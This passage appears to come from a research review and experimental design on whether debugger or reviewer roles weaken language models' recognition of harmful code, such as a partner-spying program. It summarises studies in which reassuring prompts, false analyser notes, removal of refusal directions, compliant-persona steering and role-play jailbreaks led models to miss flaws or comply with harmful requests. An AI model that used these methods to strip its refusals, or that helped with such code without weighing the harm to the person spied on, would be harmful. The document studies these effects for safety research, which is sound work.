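d′ = 1.943 − 1.717 = 0.23

c = −½ (1.943 + 1.717) = −1.83

With the strongest reassurance, the model flagged 75.5% and 54.9%, which have z-scores of 0.690 and 0.123:

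d′ = 0.690 − 0.123 = 0.57

c = −½ (0.690 + 0.123) = −0.41

With reassurance, the share of vulnerable files the model flagged fell from 97.4% to 75.5%, but its false alarms fell even more. Its threshold for flagging rose by 1.42, more than 11 times the approximate standard error. Sensitivity rose by 0.34, about 1.4 times its standard error, so that increase could be due to chance. These figures don't support the conclusion that reassurance made the model worse at recognising vulnerabilities.

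The same calculation gives the following results for all six models. In each cell, the first number is for neutral wording and the second is for the strongest reassurance.

| Model | Vulnerable flagged | Patched flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2%; 3.6% | 96.8%; 2.0% | 0.06; 0.25 | −1.88; 1.93 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5%; 79.4% | 92.8%; 66.4% | 0.23; 0.40 | −1.58; −0.62 |
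| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8%; 53.8% | 95.2%; 49.2% | 0.19; 0.12 | −1.76; −0.04 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4%; 8.5% | 68.4%; 5.2% | 0.00; 0.25 | −0.48; 1.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4%; 75.5% | 95.7%; 54.9% | 0.23; 0.57 | −1.83; −0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7%; 88.8% | 88.0%; 71.2% | 0.54; 0.66 | −1.45; −0.89 |

The threshold for flagging code rose in every model, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o-mini went from flagging almost everything to flagging almost nothing, while Opus 4.5 changed least. A weaker suggestion that the code was secure had little effect on four models but lowered GPT-4o-mini's hit rate by 23.1 points and Haiku's by 53.8. Suggesting that a vulnerability was present usually made little difference, because most models already flagged nearly every file.

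The small increases in d′ may come from a change in the model's threshold rather than a better ability to tell vulnerable files from patched ones. The simple formula for d′ assumes that the evidence of a flaw varies by the same amount in both groups. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version of the theory in which the evidence varies more among items that contain the signal, here the vulnerable files. In that case, moving the threshold can by itself change the calculated d′. Confidence ratings would help to check this, because they show how the model performs at several thresholds.

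Alexopoulos and colleagues examined 240 flags on patched files and found that about a quarter pointed to real bugs unrelated to the one the patch fixed. For Opus 4.5, the share was 57.5%. The false-alarm rates in the table are therefore too high, and the models may distinguish safe from unsafe code better than their d′ suggests. Harmless versions of the spying program would need a similar check, since a program that forwards someone's own messages could still endanger their privacy in another way.

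Many correct verdicts on vulnerable files rested on the wrong flaw. Sonnet 4.5 identified the actual vulnerability in only 42.4% of its flags on these files with neutral wording, and in 58.5% with the strongest reassurance. Multiplying these shares by the hit rates shows that it found the real flaw in about 41% of the vulnerable files with neutral wording and 44% with the reassurance. For Opus 4.5, the figures are about 52% and 55%.

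By this stricter measure, the reassurance did not suppress detection in these two models. Most of the flags they lost had named the wrong problem. Weaker models were more seriously affected, and GPT-4o-mini correctly identified only eight of the 247 vulnerabilities after the reassurance. Researchers therefore have to read the warnings to tell whether a fall in their number means that a model has missed real harms or has stopped raising poorly founded concerns.

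It can also be reasonable for a model to consider a user's reassurance, because the user may know something about the code, but it is hard to judge how much weight to give it. In *Represented but misread*, most post-trained models gave too much weight to the stated share of AI-written texts. A model might similarly overestimate how strongly the debugger role suggests that code is ordinary and harmless.

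### Claims that the model could have checked

A general statement that code is secure gives a model little to verify. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied claims about particular lines. They built a static analyser, which examines code without running it, and gave its notes to models acting as security auditors. Some notes were false assurances that a vulnerable function contained a safety check it lacked. Others were false alarms that a fixed function lacked a check or that its existing check did not protect it. The study used 916 pairs of functions and eleven model configurations, though not every model was tested on every function.

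Comparing false notes with true notes about the same operations isolates the effect of the falsehood. False assurances lowered the share of vulnerable functions that deepseek-chat detected from 75% to 64%. In four of seven other models, detection fell by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy on the fixed functions in any configuration. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 67% to 79%, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

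If notes changed only a model's willingness to flag code, both kinds of false note should pull verdicts towards their own claims by similar amounts. Liu and Gao measured the difference as

A = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

where P is the share of verdicts. The first bracket uses vulnerable functions and the second uses fixed ones. A value of zero means that models follow both kinds of false note equally. In the seven models that they tested after settling on this measure, the average was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24), so models followed false assurances more.

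They attribute the difference to where models look. An alarm about a missing check prompts a model to search for it, but a model assured that the check exists has a reason to stop looking. The models' answers fit this account. Deepseek-chat disputed the note in at least 80% of its answers to false alarms but only 28% of its answers to false assurances. When a separate prompt asked it to check every claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could usually tell that an assurance was false, but without that prompt it often didn't check.

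The false assurances provide the best evidence in these experiments that wording can stop a model from using an ability it has. Their effect is closer to the worry about debuggers than a general change in how much the model flags, because the model overlooks something in the code that it could have found. A request to debug could act like a false assurance if it sounds like work that somebody has already approved, as some requests seemed to in the study by Dasu and colleagues. The evidence is incomplete, though, because finding a check that exists may be easier than establishing that one is missing. The model deepseek-chat refuted every false note for fewer vulnerable functions than fixed ones, but qwen-plus disputed false assurances more often than false alarms. The design also can't give a d′ for false assurances, because the same assurance would be true of the fixed function.

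Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% in the original sample, but only from 38% to 45% on new functions, an increase that could be due to chance. Checking the notes in a separate step worked better for deepseek-chat, raising detection from 54% to 66% on functions it had not seen. The gain for qwen-plus was half as large and could also be due to chance.

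### From a defect to a harmful purpose

Unlike a vulnerability, a harmful purpose is not a defect. A reviewer would be right to call the spying program secure if it protected its stored messages perfectly. Applying these results to harm assessment therefore assumes that wording affects a model's judgement of what a program is for in much the same way as it affects the search for faults.

These experiments also asked every model to judge what the researchers were measuring, either security or correctness, even when the prompt favored one answer. A model asked to debug the spying program is not asked to judge the program's purpose. The results can show how wording changes a model's answer to a question, but not whether a role stops the model from considering a question it wasn't asked.

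*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) comes closer to testing for harmful purpose, since such packages are designed to do damage. The prompt again affected how readily models reported signs of malice, with one making them cautious and another making them report too many. The models also had trouble judging intent, and often flagged a script as malware because it contained a network command, even though the program it downloaded was safe. A model that relied on such signs would struggle to tell the spying program from its harmless counterpart.

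Judgments about a program's purpose may be especially sensitive to wording because a reviewer usually has to infer purpose from several parts of the code. Shahriar and colleagues found that asking for violations instead of compliance changed the hit rate by 23.2 points for vulnerabilities that require reasoning about how the code behaves, and by 18.0 points for those with recognisable patterns. However, models already caught most of the recognisable ones, which left less room for improvement. The sentences about consequences affected both kinds about equally.

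A debugger role could also reduce sensitivity more when the harm is plain, because sensitivity is higher to begin with. In Anthropic's tests of coding agents, d′ was above 3 for openly malicious requests, whereas it was near zero for most models reviewing the C and C++ functions. The vulnerability experiments would therefore have shown almost no sign of a large drop from a d′ of 3.

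## Whether a model that complies has still recognised the harm

If a model repairs the spying program without comment, it may have missed the harm, or it may have recognised it and helped anyway. Researchers have looked inside open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download, and found that a model can register a plainly worded request as harmful and still comply. Compliance is therefore poor evidence of a weakened harm assessment. However, none of these studies tested a debugger or reviewer role, and there are signs that models register harm less well when a request takes the form of code.

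### Reading a property from activations

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its activations at each layer are several thousand numbers for every word or part of a word. To find out how a model represents harm, researchers give it a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record the activations at the same layer and the same place in the text. They average each set and subtract:

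r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The result, r, is an activation direction. Features that the two sets share, such as being requests in English, mostly cancel out, leaving the features that distinguish them. Researchers can then measure how far a new request's activations lie along r. They can also strengthen or remove that component and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This second step matters because a property can be readable in the activations without influencing the reply.

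In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied the method to 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated candidate directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and chose the one that best controlled refusal. Removing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, while adding more of it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

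In the yoga reply, the added direction may have made the model represent yoga as harmful, or it may have triggered a refusal, which the model then completed with a typical excuse. The method can't distinguish these explanations, because chat models refuse nearly all the harmful instructions and almost none of the harmless ones. The difference between the averages therefore reflects both harmfulness and refusal.

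### Separate signals for harm and refusal

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used cases where models accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones to distinguish how models represent harmfulness from how they represent refusal. It recorded activations at the end of the user's instruction and again at the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that separate the instruction from the reply. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful requests, but by the end of the prompt they resembled those for harmless requests it accepted. The earlier activations reflected whether the request was harmful, and the later ones reflected what the model was about to do.

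The directions from the two places were almost unrelated. In Llama 2, their cosine was about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. Yet strengthening either one could make a model refuse a harmless request, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to show that they did different things. They added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a request about baking a cake, the normal answer is "No". Strengthening the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction left it at "No". If the harm direction only produced refusals, strengthening it should have favoured "No" too.

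This evidence has limits. In the comments on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a summary on the online forum LessWrong, a reader objected that a model answering "No" in this experiment hasn't declined anything. The team replied that the refusal direction may work superficially, by bringing out words associated with refusal. The result also varies between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that strengthening the harm direction reversed 33% of judgements in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 23% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. But the Llama result disappeared in a stricter test that compared the harm direction with random directions of the same strength.

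Zhao and colleagues also found that some prompts designed to get around safety training weakened the refusal signal without reversing the harm signal. Retraining a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on the harm signal either. They built a detector from the harm signal, and in Qwen2 it correctly classified 75% of prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) describes another detector that uses a model's internal states and outperforms open-source guard models. So information about harm is often available inside a model, though a detector's success doesn't show that the model itself uses it.

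These findings suggest that a debugger role could weaken the refusal signal without changing the harm signal. The model would then fix the crash but still answer correctly if asked whether the program could hurt anyone. Testing this would take care, because the team found that harm directions can differ between types of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. A direction calculated from requests about bombs might not detect covert surveillance, so a weak reading in the debugger role could mean that the researchers had measured the wrong kind of harm.

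### Strengthening a compliant persona

Researchers can calculate a direction for a character trait in the same way as for harm. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) did this for compliance in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They averaged the activations recorded under eight instructions to answer fully, did the same for eight instructions to be evasive, and subtracted one average from the other. They then strengthened the compliant direction at a fairly late layer while the model answered 313 harmful requests.

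The table shows how often each model refused.

| Change to the model | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Compliant persona strengthened | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona strengthened, then removed at the same layer | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona strengthened, then removed two layers later | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona strengthened, random direction removed | 1.6% | 32.3% |
| Persona strengthened, refusal strengthened at an earlier layer | 2.6% | 23.0% |
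| Persona strengthened, refusal strengthened at a later layer | 42.8% | 69.6% |

Strengthening refusal worked only after the layer where the persona took effect, and removing the persona restored refusals. Zhong and Li infer that the model still computes a refusal under the persona but doesn't express it. If so, a compliant model has already carried out most of the computation that normally leads to a refusal, which would support the view that it recognises the harm and helps anyway.

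The return to 96.8% is weaker evidence than it looks. Removing the persona at the layer where it was added mostly undoes the change, so we would expect refusals to return whatever the persona had been doing. Removing it two layers later is a better test, because the persona has had some chance to affect the computation. Refusals in Llama still rose to 85.9% in that test, but only to 49.8% when the persona was removed four layers later. The persona's influence seems to spread quickly to parts of the activations that the removal doesn't reach.

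The replies also fit the inference only partly. Under the compliant persona, 42.2% of Llama's replies were harmful, while 56.2% were neither refusals nor harmful. Zhong and Li call this second group degenerate and describe it as typically incoherent or off topic. More than half of the replies therefore don't look like those of a model that recognised the harm and complied anyway. The change had not damaged the model in general, since its answers to 50 harmless questions all remained coherent.

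The attempt to restore refusal at an earlier layer has a similar problem. In Llama, 95.8% of the resulting replies counted as harmful, yet they averaged only 0.01 on a 0-to-3 scale of how much harmful information they contained. Such replies are probably not real compliance, so this condition provides little evidence about where refusal was blocked. Zhong and Li recognise that it may have introduced a separate fault, and they base their main claim on removing the persona instead.

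The study also didn't measure whether the model recognised harm, only refusals and the content of replies. The compliant direction isn't a pure measure of character, because it came partly from instructions about refusing. One of the eight compliant instructions would suit a debugger, since it asks the model to answer as a knowledgeable professional would answer a colleague. But others tell the model not to replace answers with refusals, and several of the evasive instructions tell it to refuse. Still, the compliant direction isn't simply the reverse of the refusal direction, because their cosine was only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen.

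Nobody has measured whether a debugger prompt moves a model in this compliant direction. If it does, the study's results predict fewer refusals without a loss of the earlier processing that leads to them. The debugger role lies close to the ordinary assistant on the Assistant Axis, but a model in that role could still become more compliant, because the compliant direction has little overlap with that axis (a cosine of 0.10 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen).

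### Written roles instead of edited activations

A written role may do more than strengthen one direction in a model's activations. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) studied role-play prompts in Falcon-Mamba, whose internal design differs from that of most language models. With only the persona component removed, 79.5% of the harmful requests still succeeded. The rate was 38.0% with only refusal strengthened and 17.5% with both changes. If the persona component had only been blocking an intact refusal, removing it should have been enough.

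*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) provides the closest evidence on written roles. It compares harmful requests with harmless counterparts. When role-play overcame a refusal in three small models, the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests kept 75% to 80% of its usual strength at the request, but only 9% to 14% where the answer began. When the model still refused, the difference kept 26% to 30% of its strength there. The role description had less effect on harmful replies than the scenario and the task instructions did.

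For the spying program, this suggests that "fix this crash" could matter more than "you are a debugger", and that the model could recognise the man's request as harmful without this much affecting its reply. But the role-play prompts were written to overcome refusals, unlike an ordinary debugger prompt. They also left the harmful request plainly visible, while the request that follows a debugger prompt may not mention anything harmful.

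### How much moral judgement goes into a refusal

So far, "recognising harm" has meant that a harmful request produces a certain signal. A model might produce that signal without using everything it can work out about right and wrong. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* examined this in OLMo-3 7B, using 42 pairs of similar requests with opposite moral outcomes. In one illustrative pair, one request asks for help embezzling an employer's money and the other asks for help handling it honestly, much like a harmful program paired with a similar harmless one.

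The experiment copied part of the activations from one request into the other and measured how much this shifted the model's refusal and its moral judgement. The copied part lay along a set of directions that distinguish moral from neutral text. If refusal and judgement depended on the same moral information, copying along more of these directions should have shifted both. The table gives each shift as a share of the shift from copying all the activations.

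| Moral directions copied | Judgement | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Judgement kept shifting as more moral information was copied across, but refusal levelled off at about a quarter. Copying a single direction for harm shifted refusal by 0.33, at least as much as copying all 16 moral directions together. Refusal in OLMo-3 therefore seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm and only a little on the model's wider moral judgement. The pattern appeared in both the original 23 pairs and 19 new ones. But the estimated difference between judgement and refusal was 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, so 42 pairs were too few to establish it firmly.

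Removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3 supports the same conclusion. Refusals fell from 25% to zero, while the model's moral judgement score hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75). If the crash report contained no signs of harm, such a model could help with the spying program in any role and still condemn it when asked.

Llama 3.1 8B behaved differently. Copying moral directions shifted its refusal by 0.85 and its judgement by 0.79, while copying only the harm direction shifted refusal by 0.59. Its refusals therefore seem to draw on broad moral information. Removing its refusal direction also lowered its accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60.4%, while removing random directions left accuracy at about 75%. In Llama, whatever suppresses refusal might therefore also damage judgement. Zhong and Li studied the same model, so their conclusion that the persona leaves earlier processing intact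 needs some caution. Qwen2.5 7B fell between the two, but there were too few pairs to classify it.

The fourth model, GPT-OSS 20B, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its refusal direction resembled its harm direction, although the study didn't test this by copying activations. Arguments could also change its decisions, which is more relevant to a debugger. When the researcher began the model's reasoning with an argument against a harmless request, the model refused all 7 requests tested. An argument for a harmful request changed 6 of 10 refusals into compliance, and 5 of 10 when the researcher repeated the test. A debugger role might lead a model to supply such an argument itself, for instance that its job is only to fix the crash. This would be a version of role morality, and the reasoning could show that the model had noticed the harm before setting it aside.

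### When ethics-related features become prominent

Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, gave the model 54 moral prompts and ranked its neurons (single units of the model) by how strongly they responded. They used Transluce, a tool that describes in words what each neuron responds to, and counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained words such as "moral" or "harm".

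About 5% of the neurons were ethics-related in every group of prompts, but their position in the ranking varied. In 31 versions of the trolley problem, where someone can sacrifice one person to save five, the first ethics-related neuron typically came third. It typically came ninth in both the group of assorted dilemmas and policy questions and the group of professional role-play prompts. A request to rank five moral foundations was full of moral vocabulary, but its first ethics-related neuron came 78th. For questions about healthcare and tax policy, the first came 43rd and 42nd, respectively.

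Dasdan and colleagues conjecture that concrete harm to identifiable people, more than moral vocabulary, brings ethics-related features to the top. On this view, a model acting as a debugger would respond mainly to the technical content of a crash report because the report doesn't mention anyone who could get hurt. Adding a sentence about the partner whose messages the program forwards could make ethics-related features more prominent, much as seeing a burned Pinto revived Gioia's concern. Attention to how a program works would then not weaken a model's response, as long as the details include the person it affects.

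One of the professional role-play prompts involved technical work, casting the model as an engineer deciding whether to deploy a racially biased crime-prediction system. Its first ethics-related neuron ranked 15th, behind neurons described in legal and algorithmic terms, as we would expect if technical settings push ethical features down the ranking. But the first ethics-related neuron ranked third for a prompt about a mayor and a refugee facing execution, and 37th for one about a surgeon implanting memories in a dying child, so a professional role has no consistent effect. The surgeon prompt is also an exception to the conjecture about concrete harm, as is a question about America's role in the world, which mentions no identifiable victim but had an ethics-related neuron in second place.

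The audit is exploratory, and its rankings are fragile. Relabelling a single neuron as unrelated to ethics would move the typical rank of the first ethics neuron in the trolley prompts from third to sixth or seventh. The scores also combine the model's response to the prompt with its activity while writing the answer, so a high-ranking ethics neuron may reflect moral language in the answer. Most importantly, the audit didn't test whether changing any neurons would change the verdict. A low-ranking ethics neuron may still affect the answer, and legal or medical neurons may carry morally relevant information.

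### Harm in code and in larger models

Most of this evidence comes from requests that state their harmful purpose in ordinary language. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also tested requests disguised as code. Successful persona prompts weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact, as in the other studies. The disguised requests produced neither signal when the model read them, and its activations were much like those for harmless requests.

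Signs of recognition often returned while the model was writing its answer, strongly for the persona prompts and moderately for the code. By then the model had usually committed to helping, so the recognition came too late to prevent the harmful reply. A model acting as debugger could likewise start repairing the spying program before its activations show any sign of harm. If the signal then became strong enough, the model could add a warning after the fix, but the study didn't test for one.

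There are two reasons not to apply the result directly to debugging. The disguises were deliberate attempts to hide a request, whereas the spying program might contain a plainly named function for forwarding messages. Chua and colleagues also calculated their harm direction from ordinary requests, and they suggest that including disguised requests could help the direction cover them. The missing signal may therefore reflect a limit of the measurement as well as of the model. Still, this is the best evidence from inside a model that it can miss harm when it has to infer the purpose from code. The evidence concerns the form of the material, so it would also apply to a model given no role.

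*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that the direction for refusing harmful requests was much the same across tasks. If that extends to programming, models probably don't have a separate refusal mechanism for repairs. A lower refusal rate for repairs would more likely mean that the request activates the shared mechanism less strongly, either because the model recognises less harm or because the harm it recognises has less effect on its decision.

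The studies of persona, moral judgement and ethics-related neurons all used models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, but there is some evidence from larger ones. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in models with up to 72 billion parameters, and Chua and colleagues extended their analysis of harm and refusal to Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. In the larger Llama, the harm and refusal signals were most distinct at about the same relative depth as in the 8B version. The larger models were also easier to manipulate into giving harmful replies before the team retrained them, which Chua and colleagues attribute to a better understanding of the prompts.

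A more capable model acting as a debugger should be better at working out that the spying program reads someone else's messages, and so more likely to recognise the harm. It may also be better at inferring from a role prompt which concerns to raise. These studies can't show which effect is stronger in the leading proprietary models, because they covered only models whose activations outside researchers can access.

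## A direct test of the debugger and reviewer frames

Outside researchers can't read activations in the leading proprietary models, but they can send these models the same program under different role prompts and compare the replies. None of the studies described so far did this with harmful code, but researchers could adapt the design of a similar experiment in medicine.

### Dangers that nobody asked about

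*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) uses 64 short radiology scenarios, each describing a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as a life-threatening form of collapsed lung. When asked for all clinically significant findings, four models reported the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the dangerous finding in 8% of scenarios, GPT-4o-mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. In a later test of larger models, GPT-5 never reported it when asked about the nodule, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so in at least 83% of scenarios.

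This is strong evidence that an ordinary, narrow instruction can stop some models from volunteering a danger they can describe. But Shin varied the task, not the role, and the comparison had no neutral condition, because the broad instruction asked for everything important. Length may also matter. In a related test, replies to a single question about the nodule averaged 189 characters, against 1,770 for an open analysis. A test of roles should therefore keep the request and expected reply length the same.

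Shin counted an omission only if the same model had reported that finding under the broad instruction. This excludes dangers the model could never have described, but it also means the measured gap can't be negative, so the method could not reveal a role that made models more alert. If replies vary from run to run, a model will also omit some findings it happened to report the first time, whatever the instruction. A safer design would screen the programs in separate runs, by asking directly whether each could hurt anyone, and then compare roles on fresh runs.

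### Roles, tasks and twins

The experiment pairs each of six roles with each of four tasks: writing, fixing, reviewing and explaining a program. Including every combination, even odd ones such as a debugger who has to write a new program, separates the effect of the role from the effect of the task.

| Role | Reason for including it |
|---|---|
| None | Shows what the model does with the request alone |
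| Debugger | Directs attention to making the program run |
| Style reviewer | Represents review that improves code |
| Security reviewer | Represents review that keeps bad code out |
| Travel agent | Shows the effect of having any role at all |
| Product owner | Directs attention to what the program is for |

A product owner decides what a software team's program should do for its users. This role should direct the model's attention to the program's purpose, but the model may then focus on the man who wants the spying program and not on his partner. If so, attention to purpose isn't enough to make the model notice the harm.

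The two main comparisons keep the task the same. They compare the debugger role with no role for fixing a program, and the style reviewer role with no role for reviewing it. Comparisons between tasks are secondary because the tasks also differ in how much they help a harmful user.

*Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) presented five open-weight models with 140 scenarios, each in two versions. One asked the model to identify a harm, in a role such as auditor or reviewer, and the other asked for help in committing it, in a role such as architect. In 79% of the surveillance cases, the models recognised the harm in the first version but gave substantial help in the second. The two versions differed in role, task and stated intention, so any of these could explain the result. A model that recognised a harm when asked to look for one may also not have considered it when asked to help.

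Bugaud's results do help with the choice of programs. The open-weight models gave substantial help with 85.7% of surveillance requests but only 14.7% of those about human trafficking, so the programs should cover several kinds of harm. The programs also shouldn't be too blatantly harmful. Claude Opus 4.7 helped with only 0.2% of the harmful requests on average, and if a model refuses nearly everything in every role, we can learn little from its actions about how the roles affect it. A small pilot can identify programs that draw mixed responses.

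The researchers pair each harmful program with a harmless one and prepare two versions of each pair. In one version, the user states the purpose, such as seeing the messages his partner receives or seeing his own messages on his tablet. In the other, the user doesn't state it, so only the code shows the difference. For example, the spying program hides its icon, while the harmless one asks the phone's owner to approve the second device. For the writing task, which starts without code, the request lists the same features. Programmers who haven't been told which program in each pair is harmful then try to identify it, and the researchers drop any pair where the programmers can't.

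Six roles, four tasks, two kinds of program and two ways of conveying the purpose make 96 combinations.

### Four measures

Researchers first measure what the model mentions unprompted, because this best captures what it attends to on its own. They record whether the reply says what the program is for and whether it mentions anyone affected other than the user. Only a concern about such a person counts as a flag. For example, "This forwards messages to another phone" describes the program's purpose but doesn't judge whether it is harmful, so it isn't a flag. Flags on harmful programs count as hits and flags on their harmless twins count as false alarms. Researchers use these to calculate d′ (sensitivity) and c (response bias) for each role.

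The second measure is a rating from 0 to 10 of how badly the program could hurt someone. It needs a separate arm, in which the model receives the same role, task and program but gives only the rating. Asking for a rating before the repair could restore attention to harm that the role may have suppressed, and asking afterwards might lead the model to defend help it had already given. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) found that models mentioned hints they had received in 20.7% of cases unprompted, but confirmed seeing them in 99.4% when asked directly. Some of those confirmations may have been mere agreement with the question. Comparing twins guards against this problem in the ratings, because a model that agrees that every program is harmful will rate both members of a pair alike.

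The ratings may vary little between roles. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, with and without distractions such as irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories. The distractions often changed how many features the models listed, but the lists' content stayed similar. Because those models were told to look for moral features, a debugger prompt could leave the ratings unchanged and still make a model less likely to mention harm unprompted.

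For the third measure, the action, researchers record whether the model helps fully, helps partly, asks a question or refuses. They record warnings separately and run each repaired program to see whether it still crashes, but they don't count a failed repair as a refusal. *RedVox* (2026), a safety test for speech models, has a separate category, "safe by accident", for replies that are harmless only because the model misunderstood the request. A failed attempt to fix the spyware belongs in the same category.

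The fourth measure, an internal harm signal, is available only in open-weight models. Researchers record it after the model has processed the request and again while it writes. They should calculate the activation direction from other programs and their twins, because a direction based on plainly worded requests may miss harm that appears only in code.

### How many programs

Suppose that a model flags 90% of harmful programs without a role and 80% as a debugger. The number of programs needed in each arm to detect this fall is

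n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. This gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 programs in each arm.

To show that the fall is specific to harmful programs, researchers have to compare it with any fall among the twins. If the model flags 20% of twins in both roles, the sum gains two more terms of 0.16, and n rises to 447, or about 450 in each of the four cells. The comparison is a fair test of sensitivity at these rates, because if the role only raised the threshold, lowering hits from 90% to 80% with d′ unchanged, false alarms would fall from 20% to 10%, and the two falls would be equal.

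These figures assume that each arm uses different programs. Giving the same programs to the model in both roles is more efficient, because programs that it always flags or never flags then add no noise. The sum in the formula becomes

b + c − (b − c)²

where b is now the share of programs flagged only without the role and c the share flagged only with it (not the criterion). If 12% of harmful programs lose their flag and 2% gain one, the sum is 0.13, and 102 programs are enough. If 3% of twins also change in each direction, independently of the harmful programs, the test of specificity needs about 150 pairs instead of 450 programs per cell.

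Savings of this size are realistic. When Shahriar and colleagues changed the description of a program's author, GPT 5.2 changed its verdict on only 28 of 435 vulnerable functions. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared models on shared questions and found that pairing typically reduced the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.15. Kotawala also warns against taking the result of a standard calculator for separate samples and multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the two sets of answers. With three common tools, this shortcut gives only half the required number of questions.

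Running the same program many times is a poor substitute for testing more programs. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), 13 runs of each coding task gave as much information as between one and about five independent tasks, depending on the model and the outcome. One part of that study found a wording effect of 27.6 points in one model, but the result was inconclusive because that part could reliably detect only effects of about 35 points or more.

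Even with pairing, 450 pairs would be a sensible number, because nobody knows beforehand how many verdicts will change and testing several roles requires a stricter significance threshold for each. Holm's procedure is a common choice, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies it across all the comparisons. With 96 combinations, the full design would produce 43,200 replies per model, not counting the ratings arm. A team with less money could run all the combinations on 150 pairs and use 450 only for the two main comparisons.

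One statistical model can analyse all the roles together. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, treats the compared conditions as fixed and the questions as a random sample. For flags, a suitable version is

z(P) = −c + d′h + u

where P is the chance of a flag, h is ½ for a harmful program and −½ for its twin, and u allows some pairs to attract more flags than others. Each role has its own c (again the criterion) and d′, so the analysis estimates directly whether the debugger role changes the threshold or the sensitivity.

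Showing that a role has no effect takes as much preparation as showing that it does harm. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method, which Kaplan used to measure how optimising the way a model runs affects the quality of its output. Three of that method's safeguards would work here. The first is to compare two samples from the same model under identical conditions, which shows how much verdicts change by chance. The second is to include a condition known to have an effect, such as an instruction to look for ways the program could hurt people. If that doesn't raise the number of flags, the measure is faulty. The third is to decide beforehand which differences are too small to matter. If the limit is five points and 3% of verdicts change in each direction by chance, about 210 programs are enough to show that a role has no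 important effect.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what should change when a model gets the debugger role and the task stays the same.

| Explanation | Unprompted concerns | Harm ratings | Action | Internal harm signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't consider harm | Fewer, mainly about harmful programs | Unchanged | More help with harmful programs | Weaker during the work |
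| It judges harm less well | Less difference between harmful programs and twins | Less difference between them | Less difference between them | Less difference between them |
| It needs more evidence before speaking up | Fewer about both, with d′ unchanged | Same difference between them | More help with both | Unchanged |
| It recognises the harm and helps anyway | Unchanged or fewer | Unchanged | More help with harmful programs | Unchanged, but a weaker refusal signal |
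| The task itself does less harm | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged, but varies between tasks | Unchanged |

The first two rows would support the claim that the role suppresses harm assessment. In the first, the model can still judge harm but doesn't do so unless asked. In the second, its judgement is worse even when asked.

A model that doesn't consider harm can behave just like one that recognises it and says nothing. Both fix the crash without comment and rate the spying program as highly harmful when asked. Researchers may be able to use the internal signal to distinguish them in open-weight models, but they need another method for proprietary models.

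### Asking about purpose first

In a further arm, the model answers the question "What is this program for, and who is affected?" before carrying out the task. A model that hadn't considered the harm should then respond differently to the man's request, while one that had recognised it and helped anyway should mostly continue to help. The test can't separate these cases perfectly, because the question may also suggest that the user wants to hear concerns.

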